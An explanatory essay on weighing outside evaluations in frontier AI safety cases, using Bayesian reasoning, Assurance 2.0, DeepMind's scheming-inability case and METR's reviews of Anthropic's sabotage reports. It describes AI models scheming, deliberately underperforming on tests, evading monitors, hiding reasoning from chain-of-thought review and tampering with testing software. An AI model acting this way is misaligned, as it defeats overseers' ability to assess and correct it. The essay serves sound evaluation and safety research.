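# How much weight outside evaluations should carry in an AI developer's safety case

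## Safety cases and what outsiders contribute to them

A safety case is an organised argument that uses evidence to show why a system is safe enough for a stated use. The organisation that builds or runs the system usually writes it, and a board or regulator relies on it to decide whether to go ahead. Engineers use the wider term "assurance case" for such arguments about any property, such as security. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, say the method was formally introduced in the British nuclear industry in 1965. Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024), in *Safety cases for frontier AI*, attribute its later spread to a series of industrial accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s. Until then, assurance had mostly meant following set design rules, and critics objected that these gave developers little reason to examine the safety of a system as a whole. The rail,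 petrochemical, defence and aerospace industries all adopted safety cases. Since 2024, AI developers and government researchers have been adapting them to frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models.

Outside bodies also contribute to these cases by testing the developer's models and reviewing its reasoning. Whoever decides on the case has to judge how much weight to give these findings.

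A safety case has to explain why good test results are enough to show that a system is safe, and its reader starts by assuming that the system is unsafe. Buhl and colleagues name four parts: the scope (the conditions under which the argument holds, such as who has access to the model), the objectives (what "safe enough" means), the arguments that the system meets those objectives, and the evidence for the arguments. The objectives are hard to write. In the sketch by Buhl and colleagues, a risk is unacceptable if the yearly chance of an event that kills at least 1,000 people is one in ten million or more. Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024), in *Safety case template for frontier AI*, wrote only "no unacceptable cyber risk", because in their view nobody could yet reliably evaluate a numerical limit for such models. Critics of the method say that it breeds false assurance, since an adequate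 case is difficult to write and review. Buhl and colleagues concede that there is little empirical evidence that safety cases work, though most practitioners believe they do.

### A small invented case

The simplest safety argument for an AI model is that it is unable to do serious harm, even without safeguards. Goemans and colleagues call this an inability argument and provide a template for one about cyberattacks. More capable models need other arguments, such as that their safeguards work. *Safety case template for ‘inability’ arguments*, by the British AI Security Institute researchers who worked on the template, predicts that these other arguments will still rest partly on claims of inability.

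The invented case below follows the same pattern on a much smaller scale. X stands for making a person with no technical training as good as a junior security professional at finding flaws in power grid software.

| Part of the case | Content |
|---|---|
| Top claim | This model, as the developer offers it to the public, cannot do X. |
| Sub-claim 1 | The developer's 40 security puzzles are a fair stand-in for X: a model able to do X would solve at least 12. |
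| Evidence for sub-claim 1 | An experiment in which junior professionals solved 12 or more puzzles, and untrained people with a search engine solved two or three; written opinions from security experts. |
| Sub-claim 2 | The model solves fewer than 12 puzzles even when testers try hard to make it succeed. |
| Evidence for sub-claim 2 | A test report: the model solved 5. |
| Defeater | The testers may have missed prompts or tools that would have let the model solve more. |

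The top claim is too broad to test directly, so the developer replaces it with a claim about puzzles. Sub-claim 1 permits this replacement. Feakins and colleagues make a related criticism of the Goemans template, that it gives evidence for its claim about novel kinds of cyberattack but no argument connecting the evidence to the claim. The developer in the invented case would make the same mistake by writing "solved 5 of 40" beneath the top claim and leaving sub-claim 1 unstated, even though much of the doubt is about sub-claim 1.

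A defeater is a reason to doubt a claim, the evidence for it, or the step from the evidence to the claim. The one in the table concerns elicitation, the effort that testers put into getting a model to show its full ability. The doubt is realistic. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) cites a cyber test by the AI Security Institute in which raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens (units of text) improved performance by up to 59%, and performance was still rising at the top of the range. The claim would still hold after a gain of that size if the model had solved 5 puzzles, which would become 8, but not if it had solved 9, which would become 14. For this reason, the AI Security Institute advises less confidence in an inability argument as scores approach the threshold. The developer can test more thoroughly until the doubt is gone, or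 accept the doubt and give a reason, which makes it a residual doubt.

Feakins and colleagues' more fundamental criticism is that AI safety cases rest mainly on the developer's failure to find a problem shortly before release. An aircraft engine, by contrast, is safe to fly because of engineering decisions that began long before anyone tested it, and the bird-strike test is one step among many. If the criticism is right, an AI safety case depends far more on test results than an aviation one does, and a mistake in a test does correspondingly more damage. A good outside check is therefore more valuable, but trusting a bad one is also more harmful.

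### Who writes, reviews and decides

Buhl and colleagues describe a process with three roles. The developer writes the case, a reviewer inside or outside the company checks it, and a decision-maker uses it to say yes or no. In nuclear power, petrochemicals and rail, a regulator must approve the case before it grants a licence, so one body both reviews and decides. For AI companies, they sketch an internal version in which one team writes the case, another reviews it and senior management decides. The writers can cite an outside finding as evidence, or a reviewer can later raise it as an objection.

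*Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) adds a condition on the last role, which is that the person who decides must understand the safety case. A good safety case used to be reasonable evidence that at least its writers understood the system. Barrett and colleagues warn that this may no longer hold, because teams work under time pressure and an AI system can draft a coherent document that nobody has thought through. They propose a personal statement from the decision-maker, itself a small safety case, that sets out what he or she can explain, predict and challenge, and what he or she does not understand. They have devised tests for such a statement but have not yet tried them on anybody. The condition is particularly relevant to outside reports, which are of little use to a decision-maker who cannot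 tell which claim in the safety case they bear on.

Companies that build products on a model also have to make a decision, and they have less information to base it on. According to Barrett and colleagues, frontier developers do not currently give their customers a safety case for the model as a component.

### What outsiders supply

The developer knows its own model best and has the strongest commercial reason to find it safe. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) write in *Frontier AI Auditing* that company statements may draw on inside access but lack credibility, while outsiders may be free of conflicts of interest but often lack the access they need to assess risk. In the cyber template, for example, Goemans and colleagues note that commercial pressure could lead evaluators to choose test tasks that the model does badly on, and they suggest that an outsider validate the choice.

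An outside evaluation is any test, review or investigation by a body other than the developer. Such evaluations vary widely, and the Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) sorts them by purpose into confirmation, robustness and supplementation. The Forum is an industry body of frontier model developers, and it describes its members' own practice.

Confirmation means checking work the developer has already done. One way is to repeat its tests with the same prompts and scoring. This catches mistakes in the original run, biased scoring, and results that depend on small changes in wording. It requires a nearly identical version of the model and full records of the first test, and the Forum admits that both are often hard to get. In the invented case, a repeat would show whether 5 is the right score, but not whether the puzzles are a fair stand-in for X.

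The other way to confirm is to review the developer's method or its whole argument without running any tests. OpenAI chose this for gpt-oss, a model whose weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) anyone can download. It had deliberately fine-tuned the model for harmful tasks to estimate the worst a malicious user could do with it. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) explains that it did not ask outsiders to do the same because few organisations beyond the major laboratories have the infrastructure. Outside assessors instead spent several weeks reviewing the methods and results, and their recommendations changed the final fine-tuning process. More recently, the evaluation group METR published two reviews, in October and November 2026, each on one section of a risk report by Anthropic. Reviewers depend on what the documents contain, and the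 Forum points out that documents describe a safeguard as designed, which may differ from how it works in practice.

For robustness, the outsider tests the same safety claim by a different method that it chooses. METR, for instance, has its own task suites for autonomous work, and the evaluator Apollo Research has its own techniques for detecting scheming, the covert pursuit of goals that the developer did not intend. The Forum also includes adversarial testing in this category, in which outsiders try to break through a model's safeguards as an attacker would. Someone checking the invented case might replace the puzzles with real software that has known flaws. If the model failed there too, the top claim would gain support that does not depend on sub-claim 1. Repeating the puzzles could not provide that support. But outsiders' methods vary in quality, and a poor one can miss an ability that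 the puzzles would have shown.

Supplementation provides new test results where the developer lacks expertise or staff. Before releasing ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5, OpenAI had a panel of subject-matter experts try their own biological scenarios on a version of the model that doesn't refuse requests. The experts scored how much its guidance would help someone like themselves, compared with a novice. Such findings can be excellent, but the Forum says the aim is usually to design evaluations for the developer's internal use. The results are therefore closer to internal evidence than the outsider's name on them might suggest.

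The Forum leaves wider auditing practice out of its scope, so an investigation inside a company doesn't fit properly anywhere on its list. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes one such investigation, for which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to non-public information about how they used and monitored AI. An investigator can ask questions that can't be answered by testing the model. Brundage and colleagues mention two: under what exact conditions the developer ran an evaluation, and whether anyone softened or withheld a bad result.

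Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, divides the field differently in his notes on the forum LessWrong, separating outsiders who generate facts from those who analyse evidence. A test of dangerous capabilities produces a fact. A review of a safety case analyses facts, most of which the company itself has reported. METR's investigation of the four companies did both. Shlegeris suspects that even in the most dangerous period outsiders should produce only a small share of the facts that matter. The two activities also require different skills, and he finds it odd that works such as *Frontier AI Auditing* treat them as one. Brundage and colleagues combine them because they want an auditor to look at the whole organisation, since a sound verdict on one component can give a false picture of the total risk.

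Shlegeris's division is more useful for weighing evidence. A new fact supports or undermines one sub-claim at the bottom of the safety case. An analysis adds no facts about the model, but it can change the value of many facts at once. If a reviewer shows that the 40 puzzles are a poor stand-in for X, every score on them stops being good evidence about X, including any from another outsider who repeated the test.

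### How far one result should move confidence

In the template by Goemans and colleagues a claim is either established or not. They acknowledge that real developers will hold such claims with varying confidence, and they suggest attaching probabilities. Once a claim has a probability, Bayes' rule gives the size of the change that a new result justifies. The rule is easiest to use with odds. A confidence of 80% is the same as odds of 4 to 1, because the claim is then four times as likely to be true as false. The rule is:

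odds after the result = odds before the result × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of the result if the claim is true, divided by the probability of the same result if the claim is false.

Suppose a developer puts the odds at 4 to 1 in favour of the claim "this model cannot do X", and an outside body then tests the model. A pass means the model stayed below the danger threshold, which favours the claim. If the claim is true, the model passes 95% of the time. The other 5% allows for false alarms, such as a model that exploits a scoring loophole and gets credit for tasks it did not do. If the claim is false, the model still passes 30% of the time, perhaps because the testers failed to draw out its ability, or because it refused the tasks or deliberately underperformed. These numbers are illustrative.

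A pass has a likelihood ratio of 0.95 / 0.30, or about 3.17. The odds rise from 4 to 1 to about 12.7 to 1, which is a confidence of about 93%. A fail has a likelihood ratio of 0.05 / 0.70, or 1/14, so it counts 14 to 1 against the claim. The odds drop to 4 to 14, and confidence to about 22%. The same sums in whole numbers, for 100 models about which the developer is equally confident, look like this:

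| Result of the test | Claim true | Claim false | Share of these models for which the claim is true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass (82 models) | 76 | 6 | 93% |
| Fail (18 models) | 4 | 14 | 22% |

A fail lowers confidence by 58 percentage points, while a pass raises it by only 13, but fails are much rarer. Averaged over the 100 models, confidence after the test must still be 80%, because a developer who could expect a test to raise its confidence on average should have been more confident before running it.

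The 95% alone doesn't show how strong the evidence from a pass is. If models that can do X also passed 95% of the time, the likelihood ratio of a pass would be 1 and the result would be worthless as evidence, however careful the testers were. The more important number is the 30%, the rate at which dangerous models pass. A review of the argument has no literal pass rate, but its weight likewise depends on how probable a favourable verdict would be if the claim were false. If the reviewer approves nearly everything, a favourable verdict is almost as probable for a false claim as for a true one, so it should change confidence in the claim by almost nothing.

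In a real decision, the developer does not have the 95% and 30% figures. It has its own test results, which are already counted in the 4 to 1 figure, and an outside report by people who saw only some things and had their own interests. It has to decide how far that report should change its confidence.

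## Matching an outside result to the claim it bears on

Before the developer decides how far an outside report should change its confidence, it has to find the exact claim that the report supports. A result can be strong evidence for one claim and almost worthless for another that sounds much the same. Suppose an outside body repeats the test from the invented case and finds, as the developer did, that the model solves 5 of the 40 puzzles. To get from there to "this model, as the developer offers it to the public, cannot do X", a reader has to accept that:

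1. the result is right, so the model really cannot solve 12 of the puzzles, even with better prompts or more attempts;
2. the puzzles measure the ability in question, so a model able to do X would solve at least 12;
3. the finding carries over to deployment, so customers who give the model their own tools and data still cannot do X with it.

The repeat only checks the score. The invented case's top claim is about the public product, but the case has no sub-claim about deployment. Even a flawless outside test report would not narrow that gap.

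### What was measured and what is useful

Assurance 2.0, a method for writing and checking assurance cases, makes this distinction explicit. Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby developed it for systems such as flight controls and nuclear plants. In *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases* (2024), they require the writer of a case to bring in evidence in two steps. The first supports a claim about "something measured", for example that testers ran certain tests and exercised a certain share of the code. The second moves from that to a claim about "something useful", for example that the program contains no unreachable code. The writer has to justify the second step separately, usually by citing a theory of why that kind of test reveals that kind of fault. In the invented case, "the model solved 5 of 40" is the measured claim and "the model cannot do X" is the useful one.

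Their best illustration comes from the Second World War, when the US Army Air Force wanted to know where to add armour to its planes. It counted the bullet holes in the planes that came back and found 1.73 per square foot in the fuselage and 1.11 in the engines, which seemed to favour armouring the fuselage. But because these planes had all survived, the counts showed that a plane could take heavy damage to the fuselage and still get home. The statistician Abraham Wald therefore advised armouring the parts with fewer holes. The counts were accurate, and a second team examining the same planes would have confirmed them without learning more about where the armour should go.

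To judge how well evidence supports the useful claim, Bloomfield and Rushby ask how well it tells that claim from its rival, which is usually just the claim's negation. High confidence after seeing the evidence is not a good enough test, because confidence may have been high already. They take their measures from confirmation theory, the branch of philosophy that studies how evidence supports hypotheses. One of these measures, which goes back to the wartime codebreaking of Alan Turing and I. J. Good, is the logarithm of the likelihood ratio:

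weight of evidence = log [ P(result if the claim is true) / P(result if the claim is false) ]

Evidence with a positive weight supports the claim, evidence with a negative weight counts against it, and evidence with a weight of zero is irrelevant to it. With logarithms to base 10, the outside pass in the earlier example has a weight of log(0.95 / 0.30), or about 0.50, and the fail has a weight of about −1.15.

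A result's weight in the formula depends on the claim it is used to support. For the claim "the model cannot solve 12 of these puzzles", a pass is misleading only if something went wrong in the testing, and 30% is a reasonable allowance for that. For the claim "customers cannot do X with this model", a pass could also mislead because X doesn't require the skills that the puzzles demand, or because customers have tools that the testers lacked. If these possibilities raise the pass rate of dangerous models from 30% to 60%, the weight of the same pass drops from 0.50 to 0.20.

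Evidence can also support a claim without supporting everything that follows from it. Bloomfield and Rushby use the example of someone who draws a card and learns only that it is an ace. The probability that it is the ace of hearts rises from 1 in 52 to 1 in 4. The ace of hearts is red, yet the probability that the card is red is still one half. Support for a broad safety claim may likewise not extend to every part of it, because such claims often join a tested part to an untested one. A poor puzzle score makes the claim "The model fails the puzzles and is harmless in customers' hands" more probable, but it may not make the second half any more probable. Bloomfield and Rushby's remedy is to require evidence for each half.

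### The outside review of DeepMind's scheming case

In 2025 researchers at Google DeepMind published a safety case arguing that their model Gemini 2.5 Pro was unable to cause severe harm by scheming. They argued that a misaligned model would need two abilities to cause such harm: stealth at the level of the most skilled humans, and basic situational awareness, which means knowing facts about itself and its deployment and being able to use them. They then argued that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked at least one of these abilities, citing its poor performance on five tests of stealth and eleven of situational awareness.

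In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, Barrett, Campos Zabala and colleagues, including Bloomfield, (2026) applied Assurance 2.0 to this case. Six people each spent about a day a week on the review for three months, or roughly four person-months in all. They had little contact with DeepMind, which clarified the intended top claim before they started and could comment on a draft near the end.

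The reviewers asked three questions about each body of evidence. The first, proxy validity, is whether the tests reasonably represent the ability in question. The second, performance, is whether the results robustly show that the model does badly on those tests. The third, transfer, is how far the results support the claim that the model lacks the ability in deployment. In each case the reviewers considered whether the evidence was more likely if the claim was true than if it was false, and chose one of five ratings, from strong confirmation to disconfirmation.

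| Claim | Support from the stealth tests | Support from the situational awareness tests |
|---|---|---|
| The tests represent the ability | Moderate | Weak |
| The model does badly on the tests | Moderate | Moderate |
| The model lacks the ability in deployment | Weak | Weak |

Two of the five stealth tests provided most of the evidence. In one, the model had to carry out a subversive act and cover its tracks. In the other, it had to phrase prohibited content so that a monitoring system would miss it. A third test, of long-term strategic rule-breaking, counted for less because a model that plans badly would also fail it. The remaining two had little to do with stealth. One measured whether a model could sway people's decisions, and current models did so undetected 35–56% of the time. The reviewers treat these two tests as weak evidence for DeepMind's claim in one appendix and as weak evidence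 against it in another.

Barrett and colleagues estimated that the eleven tests of situational awareness amounted to about three distinct tests, because nine of them depended on the same insight, that the model could not finish its task without changing a configuration file. A model with situational awareness could still fail the tests by giving up early or handling tools badly. Most of the tests also ran in a single session, whereas a model in regular use can learn about its situation from stored memory, retrieved documents and repeated interaction. An outside body that reran all eleven tests would have reproduced the scores, but its results would have had the same weaknesses.

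Transfer was the weakest point in both branches. The reviewers had to draw their own model of the deployed system to see what DeepMind's claim covered. It had eleven components, including memory, tools, access controls, monitors and the people who review the model's work. DeepMind had tested only one, the language model itself. DeepMind had limited its case to "internal deployment" without saying whether this meant its own staff or all of Google, which has about 185,000 employees. It also had not defined severe harm, so the reviewers set their own threshold of losses above $1 billion, at least 100 deaths, or thousands of casualties from a single incident.

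Nobody can judge whether a result applies to a deployment without a description of that deployment. Some of the "weak" ratings therefore reflect missing information rather than signs of danger. A developer could improve such a rating without running a new test, for instance by showing that its staff use the model with no tools or memory beyond those in the tests.

The reviewers also judged the case by the standard appropriate to a deployment decision, though they could not tell whether DeepMind had used it for one or meant it as research. They set out to show that the system was unsafe, to counter the developer's bias. Their ratings are therefore on the severe side. But DeepMind had itself listed many of the same doubts, including that its tests might be too specific and that its human baselines were few and noisy. The reviewers praised the case for being unusually explicit about its weak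 points.

### Why the reviewers gave no numbers

Barrett and colleagues decided against reporting likelihood ratios. The probabilities would have been highly subjective, and the tests overlapped, so their weights could not simply be added. More precise arithmetic also would not have settled the main disagreements, which were about whether the tests measured the right thing and whether the results carried over to deployment. The two reviewers who did the weighing found that it forced them to look at the evidence from several angles, but they called the outputs "not directly useful".

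Bloomfield and Rushby (2020), who invented the method, give similar advice in *Assurance 2.0*. They do not recommend numerical values in most cases and expect most of the benefit to come from asking how probable the evidence would be if the claim were false. Their later work offers a compromise in which experts choose words and the assessor converts them to representative figures, such as 0.9 for "confident", 0.5 for "neutral" and 0.1 for "surprised". An expert who would be confident of seeing a result if the claim were true, and surprised to see it if the claim were false, has given it a weight of log(0.9 / 0.1), or about 0.95. One who would be confident of seeing it either way has given it a weight of zero. For an outside report, the second answer is the one to look out for, and an assessor can recognise it without using numbers.

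### The counter-cases

The reviewers also wrote three counter-cases, which are structured arguments that a safety case fails to justify its conclusion. They did not try to show that severe harm would occur.

The reviewers' first counter-case is about the use of test results. DeepMind had not ruled out that the model was deliberately underperforming, so a poor score was only a lower bound on its ability. The tests also recorded actions, so a model that understood its situation but chose not to act on it would have scored the same as one that understood nothing. More fundamentally, the reviewers doubt that tests of outward behaviour can ever be enough for a claim this serious, since other industries typically demand failure rates of around one in a billion for systems that can cause severe harm. Bloomfield and Rushby calculate that it would take about 115,000 years to establish by testing alone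 that an aircraft has no more than one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours. Aircraft makers need far less testing because their design work already gives them good reason to expect few critical faults. Outside testers of an AI model usually have no comparable evidence to start from.

In the second counter-case, Barrett and colleagues dispute the premise that a model would need exceptional stealth to do severe harm. DeepMind reasoned that ordinary supervision has stopped all but the most skilled humans from sabotaging the company, so a model under similar supervision would need similar skill. Barrett and colleagues cite two accidents in reply. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost an estimated $2 billion or more in the United Kingdom alone. In 2012 the trading firm Knight Capital lost over $460 million after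 a faulty software release sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes. Neither event required stealth. Knight Capital's loss is below the reviewers' own threshold for severe harm, and an accident is an imperfect precedent for sabotage. The CrowdStrike outage still shows that a single change can do severe harm once it has passed ordinary controls.

If the reviewers are right about this, better stealth tests would not fix that branch of the argument. Even if an outside body proved that the model is bad at scheming, the developer could not conclude from this that the model is harmless. The developer would need to repair the inference from the first claim to the second.

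In the third counter-case, the reviewers argue that testing a product is never sufficient without assurance about the organisation behind it. They mention safety culture, governance and the integrity of the testing software, which a model used inside the company might be able to tamper with. They also mention control over changes to the model, because developers update their models between major releases and results for one version may not apply to the next.

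### How much transfer can cost

Invented numbers can still show why an outside test is weaker evidence when its result may not carry over to the claim. In the earlier example, the 93% confidence after an outside pass applies only to the narrow claim that the model cannot solve 12 of the puzzles. It is too high for the claim "this model cannot do X", because the calculation did not account for puzzles that represent X poorly or customers with better tools.

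Suppose the developer is 80% confident in the transfer, meaning the claim that a model unable to solve 12 puzzles cannot do X in customers' hands. If the two claims are independent, so that learning the truth of one would not change confidence in the other, then

confidence in the deployment claim = 0.93 × 0.80 = 0.744, or about 74%.

*Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2025) uses the same product when a step in an argument depends on a condition that may not hold. With these figures, it matters little whether the two doubts are independent. If the 7% doubt about the narrow claim and the 20% doubt about the transfer never coincide, they add up to 27% and confidence is 73%. If the smaller doubt falls entirely within the larger, confidence is 80%. These figures describe only the support that this argument provides. The deployment claim could be true even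 if the argument failed, because the model might be harmless for some unrelated reason.

If a second outside body repeated the puzzles and got the same score, confidence in the narrow claim might rise from 93% to 99%, which would bring the deployment claim to 79%. Even complete certainty about the narrow claim would bring the deployment claim only to 80%, because repeating the same test can't raise confidence in the transfer, however careful or independent the testers are. By contrast, an outside study that raised confidence in the transfer from 80% to 90%, with the narrow claim still at 93%, would bring the deployment claim to about 84%. Such a study might test the model on real power grid software with the tools that customers use, or examine whether some people who can do X score badly on the puzzles.

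Under this rule, overall confidence falls quickly as an argument gets longer. Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, found that a fragment with seven components needed 99.3% confidence in each to reach 95% overall.

### What an evaluator should state

Whether an outside result applies to a claim depends on the test conditions, so a reader has to know them. In *Declare and Justify*, Barnett and Thiergart (2024) propose that regulators require developers to state and justify the assumptions behind their evaluations, for example that the developer has considered every relevant threat, that the test tasks are valid proxies, and that the testers elicited the model's full ability. They argue that without this justification, nobody should infer anything about a model's capabilities beyond the specific tests.

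Barnett and Thiergart consider a test a valid proxy only if success at it is necessary for success at the dangerous task. Sub-claim 1 in the invented case has this form. They think developers may be able to defend such an assumption for misuse by people, if the developers' experts understand the threat as well as the attackers do. They see no clear way to defend it for a model acting on its own, which might succeed by a route that no human would take. Their condition is too strict as a rule for weighing evidence, because a test that would detect most, but not all, dangerous models still has some weight. It is more reasonable to require it of anyone who wants to treat the claim as established.

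The proposal is for developers, but an outside result depends on the same assumptions. Barrett and colleagues list the details reviewers need from a developer, and most apply equally to an outside evaluator. An outside report on the invented case would need at least the following.

| What to state | Example | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | Version 1, as released to customers on 2 March | Another version may have other abilities. |
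| Tools | Code execution; no web access or memory between sessions | Customers may have tools that the testers lacked. |
| Safeguards | Refusals removed and monitoring off | With safeguards on, a low score may show only that the model refused. |
| Elicitation effort | Ten attempts per puzzle, with a stated token budget and no fine-tuning | A low score after little effort is weak evidence of inability. |
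| Date | Tests run from 3 to 14 March | Someone may since have found better prompts or tools for the same model. |

The entry on safeguards also determines which claim the result can support. A test with safeguards on is evidence about the product as customers receive it, while a test with them off is better evidence that the model lacks the ability. For misuse, Barnett and Thiergart suggest giving evaluators more than the public has, such as fine-tuning access to a version without safety training. If the testers fail even with these advantages, ordinary users are less likely to succeed. Some of these details may be missing because the evaluator didn't have the access needed to learn them.

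### When a result expires

Bloomfield and Rushby describe a software team that needs to show that its test oracle is sound. Testers use a test oracle to decide whether a program's output is correct. The team offers extensive checks of the oracle, all made on the previous version of the system. The requirements have changed slightly since then, and the old checks don't show how the oracle handles the changed ones. Bloomfield and Rushby conclude that the evidence has no value without more information about the oracle and the changes.

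The same reasoning applies to a new version of an AI model. Suppose the outside body tested version 1 in March and the developer releases version 2 in June. If version 2 cannot do X, version 1 would very likely have passed in March, say with a probability of 95%. If version 2 can do X, version 1 may still have passed, because the developer may have added the ability since. If that probability is 85%, the weight of the March result for the claim that version 2 cannot do X is log(0.95 / 0.85), or about 0.05, compared with 0.50 for the same claim about version 1.

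How much of an outside result still applies to a new version of a model depends on what the developer changed. Most of the old result may still count if the change is minor and unrelated to what was tested, but the developer has to show this. If it can't, the outside evaluator has to run the same tests again. A plain repeat is useful in this case because it restores confidence in the narrow claim for the model people actually use.

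A result can also stop being good evidence about deployment even if the model stays the same. If the developer gives version 1 web access and a permanent memory, it is still true that the model solved 5 puzzles in March, but the developer has lost its reason to believe the finding carries over to deployment.

DeepMind expected its scheming case to hold for "immediate successors" of the model within four months. Barrett and colleagues object that this limit isn't tied to anything measurable. They add that the case relies on the model lacking certain abilities, and that developers are actively trying to improve some of these, because planning, understanding other minds and situational awareness make a model more useful. They recommend that a developer name in advance the events that require a new assessment, such as a model update, a jump in capability or a wider deployment, and state which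 model version, setting and level of measured ability the case covers. An outside evaluator could likewise state that a finding holds for version 1 with the tools tested, and lapses if the developer adds other tools or a later version solves more than 8 puzzles.

By October 2026 Google had released a much later model and published the *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). The report includes new capability assessments, further outside testing, and, in its assessment of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear misuse, a separate discussion of evaluation awareness and deliberate underperformance. The test results for Gemini 2.5 Pro, whatever weight they deserved in 2025, are no basis for confidence in the later model.

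## What the evaluator could see and publish

An outside evaluator may find no problem because there is none, or because the developer did not give it the access needed to find one. Access therefore limits how much weight a favourable result can carry, however good the testers are.

The limit follows from the likelihood ratio. Suppose the evaluator of the invented case has to take one fact on trust, for instance that the model it tested is the one on sale. Let u be the probability, if the claim is false, that this fact is wrong in a way that lets the model pass anyway. Dangerous models then pass at least a fraction u of the time. Safe models cannot pass more than 100% of the time, so

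likelihood ratio of a pass ≤ 1 / u.

If u is 10%, a pass can count at most 10 to 1 in favour of the claim. This means a developer who starts with odds of 4 to 1 can reach at most 40 to 1, or a probability of about 98%. Better testing can bring the result closer to that limit, but the limit itself rises only with better access. The weight of a fail depends much less on access, since anyone who gets the public product to do X has shown that it can.

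### Levels of access

| Access | What an outsider can check | What it must take on trust |
|---|---|---|
| Public interface | What the product does for an ordinary customer | That a low score reflects inability and not refusal |
| Model without safeguards | Whether the model can do the task once it stops refusing | That this version otherwise matches the product |
| Visible reasoning | Whether the model wrote about being tested, gave up early or planned to fail | That training did not teach the model to keep such thoughts out of its reasoning |
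| Internal documents and interviews | How the developer trained and tested the model, and whether its public statements match its private ones | That the documents are complete and the figures in them correct |
| Employee-like access | Many of the same things, by looking instead of asking | Whatever the developer declines to show |

The third row concerns the chain of thought, the text in which a model works through a problem before it answers. It can help an evaluator distinguish a model that failed from one that chose to fail, but only if the text reflects what the model is doing. That depends on how the developer trained the model, which an evaluator cannot learn from the text. METR therefore asks the developer to confirm an "assurance checklist" of assumptions. These include that training never penalised the model for reasoning openly about deception, that nobody trained the model to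 hide a relevant ability, and that METR knows of every tool or setting that would bring out more ability. Testers who have access only to the model can establish very little of this.

In October 2026 Anthropic began giving a METR team the access in the last row. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) describes the aim as closing the gap between what evaluators and the company understand about the company's systems. Five days later METR published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers state that they worked solely from the company's internal version of the report and did not have the new access, so a reader who knew only the two dates would have given the review too much credit.

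Deep access at one level also does not guarantee access at the levels above it in the table. An evaluator may read a company's private scores for a model without ever having used the model. An outside report should therefore list what the evaluator saw and used, because a label such as "high access" leaves out too much.

Evaluators also have to decide what to conclude when a developer refuses to show them something, and Buck Shlegeris describes the dilemma this creates. If the evaluator makes its best guess, a developer with unusually bad results gains by hiding them. If it assumes the worst, readers can't take its ratings at face value, and the developer can tell its staff that the evaluator has no idea what is going on. The rating project AI Lab Watch marked Google down on security because the company disclosed little about it, and some people at Google DeepMind then found the project less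 credible. The dilemma is milder in a safety case because the developer has to show that the system is safe, so withholding a fact leaves its case with less support, whatever the evaluator suspects. The evaluator can report what it established and give its best guess separately.

### October 2025: a review that relied on good faith

In August 2025 Anthropic sent a small team at METR a draft report arguing that there was very little risk of two of its models, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, committing sabotage. Anthropic defined sabotage as misaligned actions by the models themselves that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. METR published its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) about ten weeks later, on 28 October.

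METR saw the unredacted report, a draft critique of it by a separate team inside Anthropic, and sample data from the company's alignment tests. It could also ask Apollo Research what Apollo had observed when testing an early version of Opus 4. METR considered testing Anthropic's monitors itself, but decided that its dataset did not match the behaviour the monitors were meant to detect. The review therefore rests mostly on evidence that Anthropic supplied.

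This kind of access can help a developer find its own mistakes. On the assurance checklist, Anthropic answered that training had put negligible pressure on the models' written reasoning. When METR asked for details, Anthropic looked again, found that the pressure may not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. METR later said that its questions had helped the company notice internal miscommunication. Anthropic had apparently given the wrong answer in good faith, and testing the finished model probably would not have exposed the error.

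The review offered much less protection against a dishonest developer. METR wanted to interview employees who had not seen the company's checklist answers, so that a false answer would show up as a discrepancy. Anthropic asked for volunteers and also let METR contact other staff privately. By publication, METR had interviewed one person and noticed no substantial inconsistencies. Suppose an answer was false and one in five of the relevant employees knew this and would say so. One interview would miss the problem 80% of the time, so finding no discrepancy would favor the answer being true by a likelihood ratio of only 1 / 0.8, or 1.25. Ten interviews would all miss it about 11% of the time, so finding no discrepancy in any of them would raise the ratio to about 9.

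METR also could not directly verify Anthropic's estimates of effective compute, a measure of how much a model's training was scaled up, including gains from better algorithms. Anthropic used these estimates to rule out a dramatic jump in ability between Opus 4 and an earlier model. When it published the review, METR acknowledged that it had assumed good faith on many claims and that its practices would not hold up against a developer trying to game the review.

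METR agreed that the risk of catastrophic sabotage was low. Its main objection was that a model might pursue bad aims without writing about them, particularly if training had discouraged it from mentioning them. It also thought Anthropic was too confident that evaluation awareness had not distorted its alignment tests. Neither objection changed METR's verdict, partly because the models' abilities were so limited. An earlier draft of the review listed 6 significant and 17 minor issues. Anthropic fixed many of them, so the final version lists 3 and 9. All this is good evidence that Anthropic's conclusion followed from its facts, but weaker evidence that the facts were right.

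### November 2026: deep access, redacted evidence

A year later, METR investigated how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. This matters for safety because faster research leaves less time to assess each model before the next one arrives. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked on the assessment for eleven weeks, from 12 August to 29 October, and held about fifteen interviews.

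Brinsa (2026) reports in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that Anthropic showed METR its unreleased models' benchmark scores, shared internal training metrics, and let METR question researchers who understood the figures. This was more than METR had expected, though Anthropic could decline individual requests. METR neither asked for nor received the chance to try the unreleased models, so it had to rely on Anthropic's measurements of them.

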